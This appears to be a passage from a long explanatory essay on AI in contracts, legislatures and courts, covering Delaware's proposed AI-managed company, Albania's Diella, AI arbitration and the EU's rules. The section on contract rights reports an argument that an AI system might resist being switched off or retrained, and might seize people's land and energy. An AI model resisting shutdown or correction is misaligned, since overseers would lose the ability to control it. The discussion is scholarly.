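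Each AIC would have one owner, called its member, which could be a person or an ordinary Delaware company but not another AIC. The member would have to supply a minimum amount of cash and top it up when necessary. In return, it would not normally be liable for the AIC's debts. It would lose that protection if it used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or knowingly let the AIC go beyond its stated purpose. Since some legal claims depend on intention, the draft also includes a presumption that the AI agent intended its actions and any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen.

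John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, are promoting the plan. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they argue that a ban would fail and that autonomous businesses would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. An AIC would at least give injured customers a legal entity to sue. A committee would choose which companies could take part in a 30-month trial, and each AIC would have to tell customers that it was a test and that the state did not endorse it. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out a conflict of interest, since Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme and Nay's company is helping to build it. Legislators will probably not take up the bill until 2027.

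The AI manager would have less power than the company's name suggests. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, but under the June draft only the member could start a lawsuit in the company's name. The member could also dissolve the company at any time, and an AIC that lost its member would have to close. These rules exclude an arrangement the law professor Shawn Bayern described in the 2010s, in which someone sets up a company, puts software in charge and then leaves, so the company has no owner.

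### Contract rights for the AI itself

Under Delaware's plan, the company would owe the debts, the member would take the profits, and the AI agent would own nothing. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would go further and let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue on their own behalf. They argue mainly that this would make humans safer. An AI system with its own goals has little to gain from cooperating if people can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like, so it might do better to resist them. People who expect resistance have a reason to act first. A system that could earn and keep property would have something to lose in a conflict, and both sides would gain from continuing to trade.

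The right to sue is important because it makes people's promises to an AI system believable. Without it, a company could promise the system a share of the profits and delete it once the work was done.

This argument works only if the system wants things it can get through trade and people have enough to offer. An AI system that could do everything more efficiently than people might still gain from trading with them, but it might gain more by taking their land and energy. Contract rights could also make AI systems rich enough to influence the courts and legislatures that enforce contracts. The case for these rights is therefore strongest while people still have useful things to sell and the power to enforce the rules.

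Bayern makes a more limited proposal, which is to consider each right separately. He told Parham that rights "aren't always about dignity but just about useful function". But a right to make contracts is hard to separate from a right to own property. If an AI system owns nothing, it can't pay damages, so there is little point in suing it. State laws that deny AI systems legal personhood would probably prevent them from owning anything.

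### Does someone need to be able to lose?

The argument against contracts without people is that liability, punishment and consent all require somebody who can lose something. A fine paid from an AIC's account may be no loss to the AI agent that manages the account, and nobody can imprison the agent.

Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to assign liability for what an AI agent does. The law could require every agent to have a registered person or organisation that answers for its actions, but few legal systems hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor control. Or the agent could have its own assets for a court to seize, but its victims could then recover no more than those assets. Delaware's draft combines an owner with a set of assets, but it has the same weakness as the second approach. If an AIC has $1 million and negligently causes $5 million of damage, its customers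 may have to bear most of the loss.

Ordinary companies can also run out of money, but their managers have jobs and reputations to protect and can go to prison for fraud. In Macaulay's study, firms could sack production staff who kept causing late deliveries. An AIC's manager would face none of this, so any pressure to behave well would have to come mainly through the member, who could lose its investment and replace the agent.

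That may be enough, because the repeated-dealing model requires only that a party's choices respond to what it stands to gain or lose, whether or not it minds losing. An agent that reliably protects its company's cash would respond to a fine much as a worried manager would. But it is hard to know whether an agent will reliably do this. Hadfield and Koh emphasise that the builders of AI agents can't be sure what goals the agents are pursuing, and a penalty may not deter a system whose real goal has nothing to do with money.

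Consent is a problem when AI agents sign contracts for people. A tenant whose agent signs a two-year lease has agreed to it only by choosing to use the agent. This is easier to accept if she chose the agent freely and could limit what it signed. Her consent means much less if the landlord's website provided the agent. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents supplied by a shopping platform may steer users towards what suits the platform.

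Contract can therefore function without people as negotiators, signatories or managers, and the parties can be companies. For now, it still needs people as the ultimate owners, who provide the money and can lose it. An AI system with its own property might eventually take over that role, if courts could seize the property and the threat of losing it reliably changed what the system did.

Trade on these terms would involve less trust in Baier's sense. Firms would rely on records, code and cash that could be seized, whereas Macaulay's business people often counted on each other's decency. An owner would also have less say over each deal. If an AIC's agent signed ten thousand contracts a day, the owner could not read them all, and the owner's main remaining decision might be whether to shut the company down.

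## Legislation and elected assemblies

Unlike a contract, a statute binds everyone in its territory, including people who campaigned against it. An assembly therefore needs both good judgment and legitimacy, which is the standing to make decisions that others ought to accept. Making a law involves drafting a text, finding enough agreement to pass it, authorising it so that it counts as law, and answering to the public for its effects. AI can already draft the text, and experiments suggest that it can help people agree. Whether it could authorise a law or answer for one depends on what gives anyone the right to rule.

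### Writing the text

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a law that would stop the water department from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. His prompt was 289 characters long, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), and the text took 15 seconds to produce, according to Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*. The Independent reported that Rosário submitted it unchanged to his 35 colleagues without telling them where it came from. They passed it unanimously, the mayor approved it, and it came into force on 23 November. Rosário then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fox News, that if he had revealed this earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote".

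The ordinance took effect because the councillors voted for it and the mayor approved it. Legislators have never had to write their own bills, and civil servants and lobbyists already draft many of them. A law can therefore be valid even if a machine drafted it, just as the wedding in Zwolle would have been valid if ChatGPT's script had contained the right declaration.

But drafting a bill also involves deciding what it will require. Rosário had specified who should pay for a stolen meter, and Global Voices reports that the bill also included suggestions from ChatGPT. A water bill might need a deadline for replacing the meter, or a rule for residents who falsely report thefts. Councillors can object to such details only if they notice them. According to a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima, Rosário picked a boring subject because he expected it to pass easily. The unanimous vote therefore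 doesn't show that his colleagues examined the text closely.

The United Arab Emirates has more ambitious plans. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that its government would use AI to help write new laws and to review and amend existing ones. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office would link federal and local laws to court rulings and public services, so that an AI system could track each law's effects and suggest changes. The government expected this to make lawmaking 70% faster, but that figure does not measure whether the laws would be better. That June the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National AI System" would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026.

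The Emirati plan takes little power from elected legislators because they had little already. The Federal National Council is mainly advisory, and half of its 40 members are appointed. In a country with a stronger parliament, the AI's suggestions for new laws would matter more than its drafting, since whoever decides which laws need changing largely sets the agenda. Faster drafting could also produce more bills than members have time to read. Members could use another AI system to summarize the bills, but they would then depend on it to identify what was important.

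### Finding words that a group can accept

Members of an assembly have to find a text that enough of them will support. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested whether AI could help with this. The researchers, mainly at Google DeepMind, named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate laws come from free and equal discussion.

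People in Britain, typically in groups of five, each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then wrote several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the group the statements that did best. Members criticised the winning statement, the system revised it in several ways in response, and the group chose between the new versions.

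The experiments had 5,734 participants. They preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups was about 8 percentage points higher on average after the process. The revised statements gave weight to dissenters' criticisms while still reflecting the majority's position. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly recruited to match the British population.

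A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. A skilled parliamentary negotiator might have done better, though so might a language model from 2026. More importantly, nothing depended on the outcome. Participants looked for a statement they could all accept, whereas legislators also bargain over money and favours. A member from a farming district may dislike a transport bill but vote for it in return for a new bridge. The experiments don't show whether AI can arrange such deals, or whether members would keep them.

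It is also debatable whether the participants deliberated in Habermas's sense, since they exchanged written views through the machine without talking to one another. They therefore had less chance to learn who their opponents were or why they cared. In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues argue that AI could ease the trade-off between how many people a discussion includes and how deep it goes. Something like this is already happening outside the laboratory. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, went online to propose ideas for the area's future and vote on each other's proposals, and Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to sort and summarise the results.

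In both projects, people made the final decision. The Habermas Machine predicted how participants would vote, but the participants still voted. If an assembly skipped the vote because the predictions were usually right, it would have a text that its members would probably have accepted but had not passed.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella a place in his cabinet. Ministers belong to the executive but depend on parliament's support and must answer to it, so the case bears on both authority and accountability. Diella had started as an assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama put it in charge of public procurement, the contracts through which the state buys from private companies. He told his party that decisions on tenders would pass "into the hands of Diella" and that the process would be "100%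 incorruptible", according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*.

On 18 September Diella appeared on screens in parliament as a woman in traditional costume. "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," the avatar told members, DW reported. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber (Fortune, 2025). A commentary in European Western Balkans (2025) objected that Albanian law had no provision for an AI minister, that the public had not debated the idea and that no independent body could examine how the system worked.

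Diella seems to have had far less power than Rama promised. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu 2026) reported that it was still technically a chatbot five months later. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told Shehu there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Albania's economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has also spoken of AI in procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, published by the government's Media and Information Agency.

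Thirty-nine opposition members asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that had created the post of "virtual minister" Diella. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. It said that using AI can't create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The court also said that the decrees had legal effect only on the prime minister, in a statement published in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

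The court published its reasons on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), they describe Diella as a program without legal capacity that the state uses to process data in tenders. Diella was neither an office-holder nor a ministry, so the constitution's rules on who may be a minister did not apply. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down. The opposition thus lost largely because the court agreed that Diella was not really a minister. The decrees remain in force, but the title of minister gives the software no authority.

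Rama now describes the project more cautiously. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and that behind every public decision there must be a legal mandate, a human institution and a name that people can call to account (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026). He presented a new system of centralised procurement on 17 November (*Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve*, 2026), and the official summary said that technology would support every step while people made the decisions (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). But Rama has also said that he wants AI to handle the entire procurement process (24 Orë, *Rama*). The two aims are compatible if officials merely sign what the system recommends, but then the named person would have little control over the decision.

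### Who answers for it

The people who run Diella have been held to account in ways that Diella could not be. In December 2025 a special court put senior officials of AKSHI, the agency that runs the system, under house arrest and other restrictions during a corruption investigation. Prosecutors are investigating alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). A program can't take a bribe, but it may depend on people who can, and they might write a tender to suit a friend's company or give the program false data.

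The actor Anila Bisha is suing the cabinet, AKSHI, a private company and Rama for €1 million in damages over the use of her face and voice for the avatar. Shehu reports that Bisha agreed in 2024 to lend them to the portal's assistant for a year, and that nobody told her she would become the face of a minister.

A politician who is accountable for a decision has to explain it and may lose office over it. AI could become very good at explaining decisions, replying to every citizen individually in as much detail as each one wanted, though its explanations would be useful only if they gave the real reasons. Voters could also remove an AI system by electing a party that promised to replace it. That might work as well as voting out a minister if the prospect of replacement changed the system's behaviour, or if the next system was better.

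Replacing the software would be a poor substitute, however, if it protected the people who chose it from the consequences. A prime minister who can blame a failed policy on the old model has less reason to be careful with its replacement. To prevent this, a legislature could make a named minister responsible for everything a system does in her department, including mistakes she could not have foreseen. British ministers have traditionally accepted similar responsibility for their civil servants' errors, although they now seldom resign over them.

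### The argument from legitimacy

Albania's court settled what its own constitution allows, but a country could amend its constitution. A more general argument against AI lawmakers appeals to what could justify anyone in ruling others:

1. Laws are coercive. Officials force people to obey them, including people who think them wrong.
2. Coercion of this kind needs a justification that everyone subject to it could reasonably accept.
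3. Knowing better than others does not provide one.
4. An AI lawmaker would have no claim to rule except that it knew better.
5. So people would have no duty to obey an AI lawmaker, however good its laws were.

The philosopher David Estlund defends the second and third premises in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know more than others about what governments should do, but he thinks it is a fallacy to infer that they should be in charge. His reply to the expert is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may be right that her neighbour should give up smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to break into his house and take his cigarettes. Any proposal to give power to the wise also has to specify who they are, and people can reasonably reject the choice. Educated voters, for example, may know more economics but share prejudices that nobody has measured.

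A very capable AI system would make the third premise harder to defend. If it had correctly forecast the effects of laws for twenty years, it would be hard to reasonably deny that its forecasts were better than people's. But forecasts don't determine what laws should aim for. Even if the system correctly predicted how many deaths a carbon tax would prevent and how many factories it would close, people could still reasonably disagree about whether the tax was worth it.

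The fourth premise is the easiest to reject. Legislatures already delegate decisions to unelected bodies such as central banks, and voters could in principle authorise an AI system in the same way. Its authority would then come from the vote. Estlund's argument rules out a system that takes power because it is wise, but it doesn't clearly rule out one that citizens have chosen and can dismiss.

In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas argues that people who must obey a law should also be able to see themselves as its authors. The philosopher Cristina Lafont builds on this idea in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She objects to any arrangement that expects citizens to defer blindly to a group whose reasoning they cannot check or influence, even when its decisions are good. Her targets include randomly selected citizens' assemblies with binding powers, and her objection would apply even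 more strongly to an AI legislature. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) raises a similar worry that people may be unable to follow or take part in decisions that opaque algorithms make, even if those decisions turn out well.

Many citizens today may not see themselves as authors of the law. Few have read the tax code, and someone who has always voted for losing candidates may feel that she had no part in writing the law. Defenders of the authorship view can answer that she can still argue, organise and help to repeal laws she dislikes. This is less than the word "authorship" suggests, but citizens could lose even this under an AI legislature if nobody could understand its bills well enough to object to them.

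### The case for the best results

On the instrumental view, people should use whichever political procedure produces the best results. The philosopher Richard Arneson defends this view in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), arguing that democracy is justified where it protects people's rights and interests better than the alternatives, and that nobody has a basic right to a share of power over other people's lives. On this view, if an AI system would reliably pass fairer laws, insisting on a human assembly would subject some people to avoidable injustice so that others could keep their votes.

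That is a serious objection to Estlund and Habermas. A child who dies because legislators set a poor safety standard gains nothing from her parents' right to vote. Estlund does give some weight to results. A coin toss would also treat all citizens equally, so he requires democratic procedures to do better than chance at finding good answers. He and Arneson disagree about whether a procedure that did even better would be justified despite people's reasonable objections to it.

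In practice, instrumentalists have to say which results count and who will measure them. If citizens disagree about whether liberty matters more than safety, choosing a measure of success is a political decision. Arneson can reply that there may be a right answer even if people disagree about it. But a country that hands lawmaking to an AI system on those grounds needs a way to find out if it has made a mistake. The system would be a poor judge of its own results, so an instrumentalist has a good reason to keep independent assessors, and perhaps a body with the power to dismiss the system, which could be an elected assembly.

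Suppose that for twenty years an assembly has passed every bill an AI system proposed, and the country has prospered. An instrumentalist would keep the votes only as a safeguard in case the system goes wrong. On Estlund's view, the votes may give the laws their authority, provided that members are free to vote no. On the authorship view, the value of the votes depends largely on whether the members, and the citizens who elected them, understood what they were approving.

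Members who have never refused a proposal from the AI system that drafts their bills may still be able to refuse one, but the voting record can't show whether they would recognise a bad bill. To find out, the assembly could have an independent office slip a few flawed bills in among the real ones, much as airports send fake weapons through their own scanners. If members passed a flawed bill, the assembly would withdraw it before it took effect. The assembly could also require the system to prepare two or three competing bills based on different priorities, so that members had a real choice.

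The instrumentalist could use such tests to check whether the insurance worked, and the others could use them to check whether anybody was still exercising judgment. If members repeatedly failed the tests, a country would have to give them better help, accept slower legislation or admit that the AI system was making its laws.

### A delegate for every citizen

AI could also remove the need for representatives. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a software agent that would learn their views and vote for them on each bill. At a 2025 workshop, Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation included AI delegates among the ways democratic institutions might adapt to advanced AI (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). The idea is attractive because someone who agrees with one party about taxes and another about immigration has to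 choose between them at an election, while her delegate could vote according to her views on both issues.

There is some evidence that language models can predict people's policy choices. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, gave models information about Brazilians' preferences among proposals from the two main presidential candidates of 2022. The models predicted a person's other choices better than a rule that assumed everyone always agreed with their own side's candidate. Jarrett and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to stand in for individuals in a consensus-finding process.

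Delegates that are usually right could still change the outcome of a vote. Suppose 52% of citizens support a bill, and delegates misread 10% of the people on each side. The bill gets 46.8% of the vote from supporters whose delegates vote correctly and 4.8% from opponents whose delegates don't, so it still passes with 51.6%. But if the delegates misread 10% of supporters and only 5% of opponents, the bill gets 49.2% and fails. A large number of voters cancels out random errors but not a bias that all the delegates share, and millions of delegates might run on models from the same two or three companies.

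Accurately predicting people's votes wouldn't be enough either, because a vote is also an act of authorisation. If the state correctly predicts that a woman would have supported a bill, she still has not supported it. This can be solved if she chooses her AI delegate, gives it instructions and can overrule it, as with the borrower whose AI system writes a promise on his behalf. A harder problem is that many people have no opinion on most bills until they have thought about them. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants often changed their views after reading what others had to say. A delegate working from her old opinions would miss such changes, while one that deliberated with other delegates might adopt a position she had never held.

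Delegates would also make it harder to know whom to blame. Voters can remove a representative who supported a disastrous war, but if 30 million delegates approved it, no one in particular is responsible. One solution would be to keep an elected assembly and use the delegates to tell members what their constituents probably think. Members could then depart from the delegates' advice if they were prepared to defend that choice at the next election.

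In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51% of Europeans supported replacing some of their members of parliament with an algorithm, though most British respondents opposed it. Those answers may reflect people's feelings about politicians more than what they would accept from a machine. Cowen expects the opposite reaction once the stakes are real. He thinks people will insist on debating for themselves where legitimacy lies, even though AI systems will be better at it.

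### Must members be in the room?

The pandemic showed that legislators can make law without meeting. In March 2020 members of the European Parliament voted by email, printing a ballot paper, signing it and sending back a picture. From April, the British House of Commons let up to 120 members join its proceedings by video while about 50 sat in the chamber, and in May members voted remotely for the first time. The government ended remote voting within weeks, and members then had to vote in a long, socially distanced queue. Laws passed remotely were as valid as any others, since the Commons can largely set its own procedure.

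The American constitution requires a majority of each chamber as a quorum to do business. From May 2020 until January 2023, the House of Representatives let absent members vote by proxy, and when it passed a $1.7 trillion spending act in December 2022, more than half of those voting did so by proxy. Texas sued, and the dispute, like the rabbis' disagreement about prayer by video, was about what counts as a gathering. In February 2024 a federal judge held that the quorum had to be physically present and blocked enforcement of part of the act against the state. An appeals court reversed his decision in August 2025.

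A machine could have done the proxies' work, because the House's rules required a proxy to follow the absent member's exact written instructions. The member still decided how to vote, and her constituents knew whom to hold responsible. But software that chose how to vote would be doing the job they elected her to do.

Remote voting also has risks. In February 2022 Spain's parliament passed a labour reform by 175 votes to 174 because an opposition member, Alberto Casero, had voted for it by mistake from home. He hurried to the building to correct his vote, but the speaker would not let him. Members in a chamber also press the wrong button, so such mistakes are a weak argument for requiring attendance. The risk of impersonation is a stronger argument, although a secure digital signature would prevent most of it.

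The strongest reason for legislators to meet in person is probably the bargaining they do between votes. They trade support over months, and no court will enforce a promise to back a colleague's bill next spring. Meeting in person seems to help cooperation most when promises can't be enforced. An assembly could therefore keep remote voting for members who are ill or have just had a child, and still expect the rest to attend. But attendance won't guarantee that members think for themselves, since a member in the chamber can still vote however the AI system on her phone recommends.

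## Courts, judges and juries

Courts settle disagreements about what the law requires in particular cases. In recent experiments, AI models applied legal rules at least as accurately as federal judges did. Whether courts will still need human judges therefore depends largely on what judges do besides applying rules.

### What a court adds to a correct answer

Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's £900 deposit because he says she ruined the floor. An AI system with the lease, the photographs and the relevant law could probably tell them who is right. A court would also hear them both and give reasons for its ruling. The judge would be accountable for the decision, and the ruling would end the dispute.

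The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought adjudication was distinctive because it gives the people affected by a decision a hearing, where they can present evidence and arguments. He wrote that whatever makes their participation meaningless "destroys the integrity of adjudication itself" (quoted in Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, 2022). On this view, a machine that can't respond to arguments can't be a judge. That ruled out the computers of Fuller's day, but current AI systems do change their answers when somebody points out a mistake. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron adds that a hearing shows people respect by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. It is less clear that a machine can show respect, though litigants may care more about whether it gives their evidence proper weight.

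A judge's reasons let the loser check whether the judge overlooked something, and they give an appeal court something to review. Finality matters because a tenant who wins £900 can't safely spend it if the landlord can keep reopening the case. Finality comes from the law, not from any quality of the judge, so a legislature could make an AI system's rulings final too. Courts already generally refuse to reopen a case merely because another judge would have ruled differently, and they could respond the same way to losers who complain that next year's model would have done so.

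### The rule or the sympathetic defendant

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried rewording their instructions to make the model behave more like the judges, with little success.

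Their next paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case about a passenger hurt in a car accident while getting a lift from a friend. The task was to decide which state's law applied. Some versions of the case called for a firm rule, and others for a standard that left more room for discretion. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and how sympathetic the parties were. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

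This experiment is good evidence that AI can apply a known rule to agreed facts. But it tested one narrow question, the kind federal judges often leave to their clerks, and nobody had to decide which witness was lying. It also counted any departure from the law as an error. Under a flexible standard, a judge who departs from the most obvious reading may be using the discretion the standard was meant to give.

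A formalist judge applies the rules whatever the result. Suppose the law lets a landlord evict anyone whose rent is 14 days late, and a tenant misses the deadline because she is in a coma. A formalist would evict her, while other judges might look for a way not to. Legislators can't foresee every such case, which is a reason to want judges who sometimes make exceptions. But sympathy can also favour defendants who are articulate, attractive or similar to the judge. Posner is undecided about which kind of judge is better. He pointed out that law students are formalists too, and asked his audience whether they would want students as judges.

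Telling a model to be more merciful may not solve the problem. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, while people tended to balance the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid.

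All three models are old, and developers could probably train a newer one to strike a balance. They would have to decide how much sympathy should count, and their choice would apply in every courtroom that used the model. Today thousands of judges make that choice separately, which is less consistent but gives no single person or company so much influence over the law.

AI systems also produce polished legal reasons, but Posner doubts that these reasons led to the decisions. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that fluent text is not enough for legitimate legal interpretation, and that supporters of AI have no plausible account of what else is needed. Human judges have a similar weakness. Posner spoke of a gap between how judges justify their decisions in public and how they really reach them. AI learns from the public justifications, so it may become very good at imitating them.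 Researchers can at least rerun a model with one fact changed to see whether that fact mattered, which they can't do with a judge who remembers the original case.

### Would people accept the ruling?

People might reject an accurate judge if they thought the procedure was unfair. Research in legal psychology suggests that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on this with American participants, in September 2020 and March 2021.

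In the first experiment, 1,710 people each read one story about a man called John Smith, who was denied either a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker, described as highly competent, was either a human or an algorithm. The stories also varied in whether John had a hearing and whether the reasoning was easy to follow, like a flowchart, or too complex to describe simply. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The second experiment repeated the bail story with 5,086 people.

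| Change to the story | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning that people can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

An algorithm seemed less fair than a human, by about half a point. A hearing helped the algorithm about as much as it helped the human, even though, with the algorithm, John only spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. In the second experiment, an algorithm that offered both a hearing and clear reasoning scored about the same as a human who offered neither.

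A human who also offered a hearing and clear reasoning still did better than the AI, so that result is less favourable to AI than it may sound. But many real decisions come without a hearing, and an AI judge could hear everyone.

The experiment did not detect a larger gap for the prison sentence than for the camera. Chen and colleagues estimated that, in the second experiment, doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap in perceived fairness and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. The belief that it would not understand John's perspective accounted for 12%, and the belief that he would not feel heard for 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers could not test. If the estimates are roughly right, the gap should shrink as people come to regard AI as accurate. However, nobody in the experiments lost their own case, and both experiments took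 place before ChatGPT existed.

The newest experiments examined a human judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found with 7,651 participants that this arrangement closed the fairness gap between human and AI judges overall, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

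Public opinion may therefore keep humans as judges without ensuring that they decide any cases themselves. Lawyers' attitudes may also change. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. This doesn't show that experience creates trust, because people who already trusted AI were probably more likely to start using it. The association also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells an AI service.

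### Machines that draft and people who sign

Some judges already use AI. Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026) describes a survey sent to 502 federal judges in December 2025, of whom 112 responded. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. One appeals judge wrote that he had asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not decide the case.

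Higher courts are uneasy about judges using AI. In February 2026, a federal appeals court repeated a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). The court was commenting on a trial judge who had told The Wall Street Journal that he used AI in an election case, possibly the one under appeal.

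Private arbitration has gone further. The parties to an arbitration agree to let someone other than a court decide their dispute, and courts normally enforce the result. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider, opened an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone (American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025)). The association trained the system on its own past construction awards.

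Both parties must agree to use the AAA AI Arbitrator; otherwise they get an ordinary arbitration. They submit their claims and evidence, then confirm that the AI has summarised them correctly. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the documents. A human arbitrator with special training reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that the parties never see the draft and that the human arbitrator is responsible for catching any mistakes.

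There is little evidence yet about how well this works. The association says early testing produced decisions 20 to 25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association has also said cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a much larger time saving. But as of March 2026 the system had not issued any awards (Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026)). Getting both sides to agree to use the system may be difficult once a dispute has begun, because the side that owes money often benefits from delay. Builders could avoid this problem by agreeing to it in the original contract.

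A human arbitrator who reads every document and works through the law independently will save little time, but one who reads only the AI's draft may miss whatever the AI left out. The association could test how much the human review achieves by asking other arbitrators to decide some of the same cases without the draft and comparing the results.

Courts are beginning to hear complaints about arbitrators who used AI without any such scheme. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer of the video game company asked an American court to decide whether an arbitrator had outsourced his job by using AI to help draft an award. A Canadian court has set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* calls that decision apparently novel and raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance if the award contained no obvious errors,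 such as invented cases. If nobody can, a rule against such reliance will mainly catch careless arbitrators.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A separate directive sets similar limits for police and criminal justice.

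A member state could therefore pass a law letting a machine decide small claims, if the law included adequate safeguards and respected the right to a fair trial. Estonia is the usual example, but its justice ministry denied in 2022 that it was developing an AI judge. Chen and colleagues repeat a widespread report that the country was building a system for claims under €7,000.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an official could try to avoid it by approving whatever the machine produced. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by holding that a credit agency's automated score could itself be the decision if a lender drew strongly on it when choosing whether to lend. By similar reasoning, a judge's signature might not be enough to take a ruling outside Article 22 if she always followed the software.

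The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judges to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case, and it treats similar uses in arbitration the same way. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override the output and staying alert to the risk of relying on it too much. The Act's introductory text, which guides interpretation but does not create a duty by itself, adds that the final decision in court must remain "a human-driven activity". The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as these.

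### A right to a human decision

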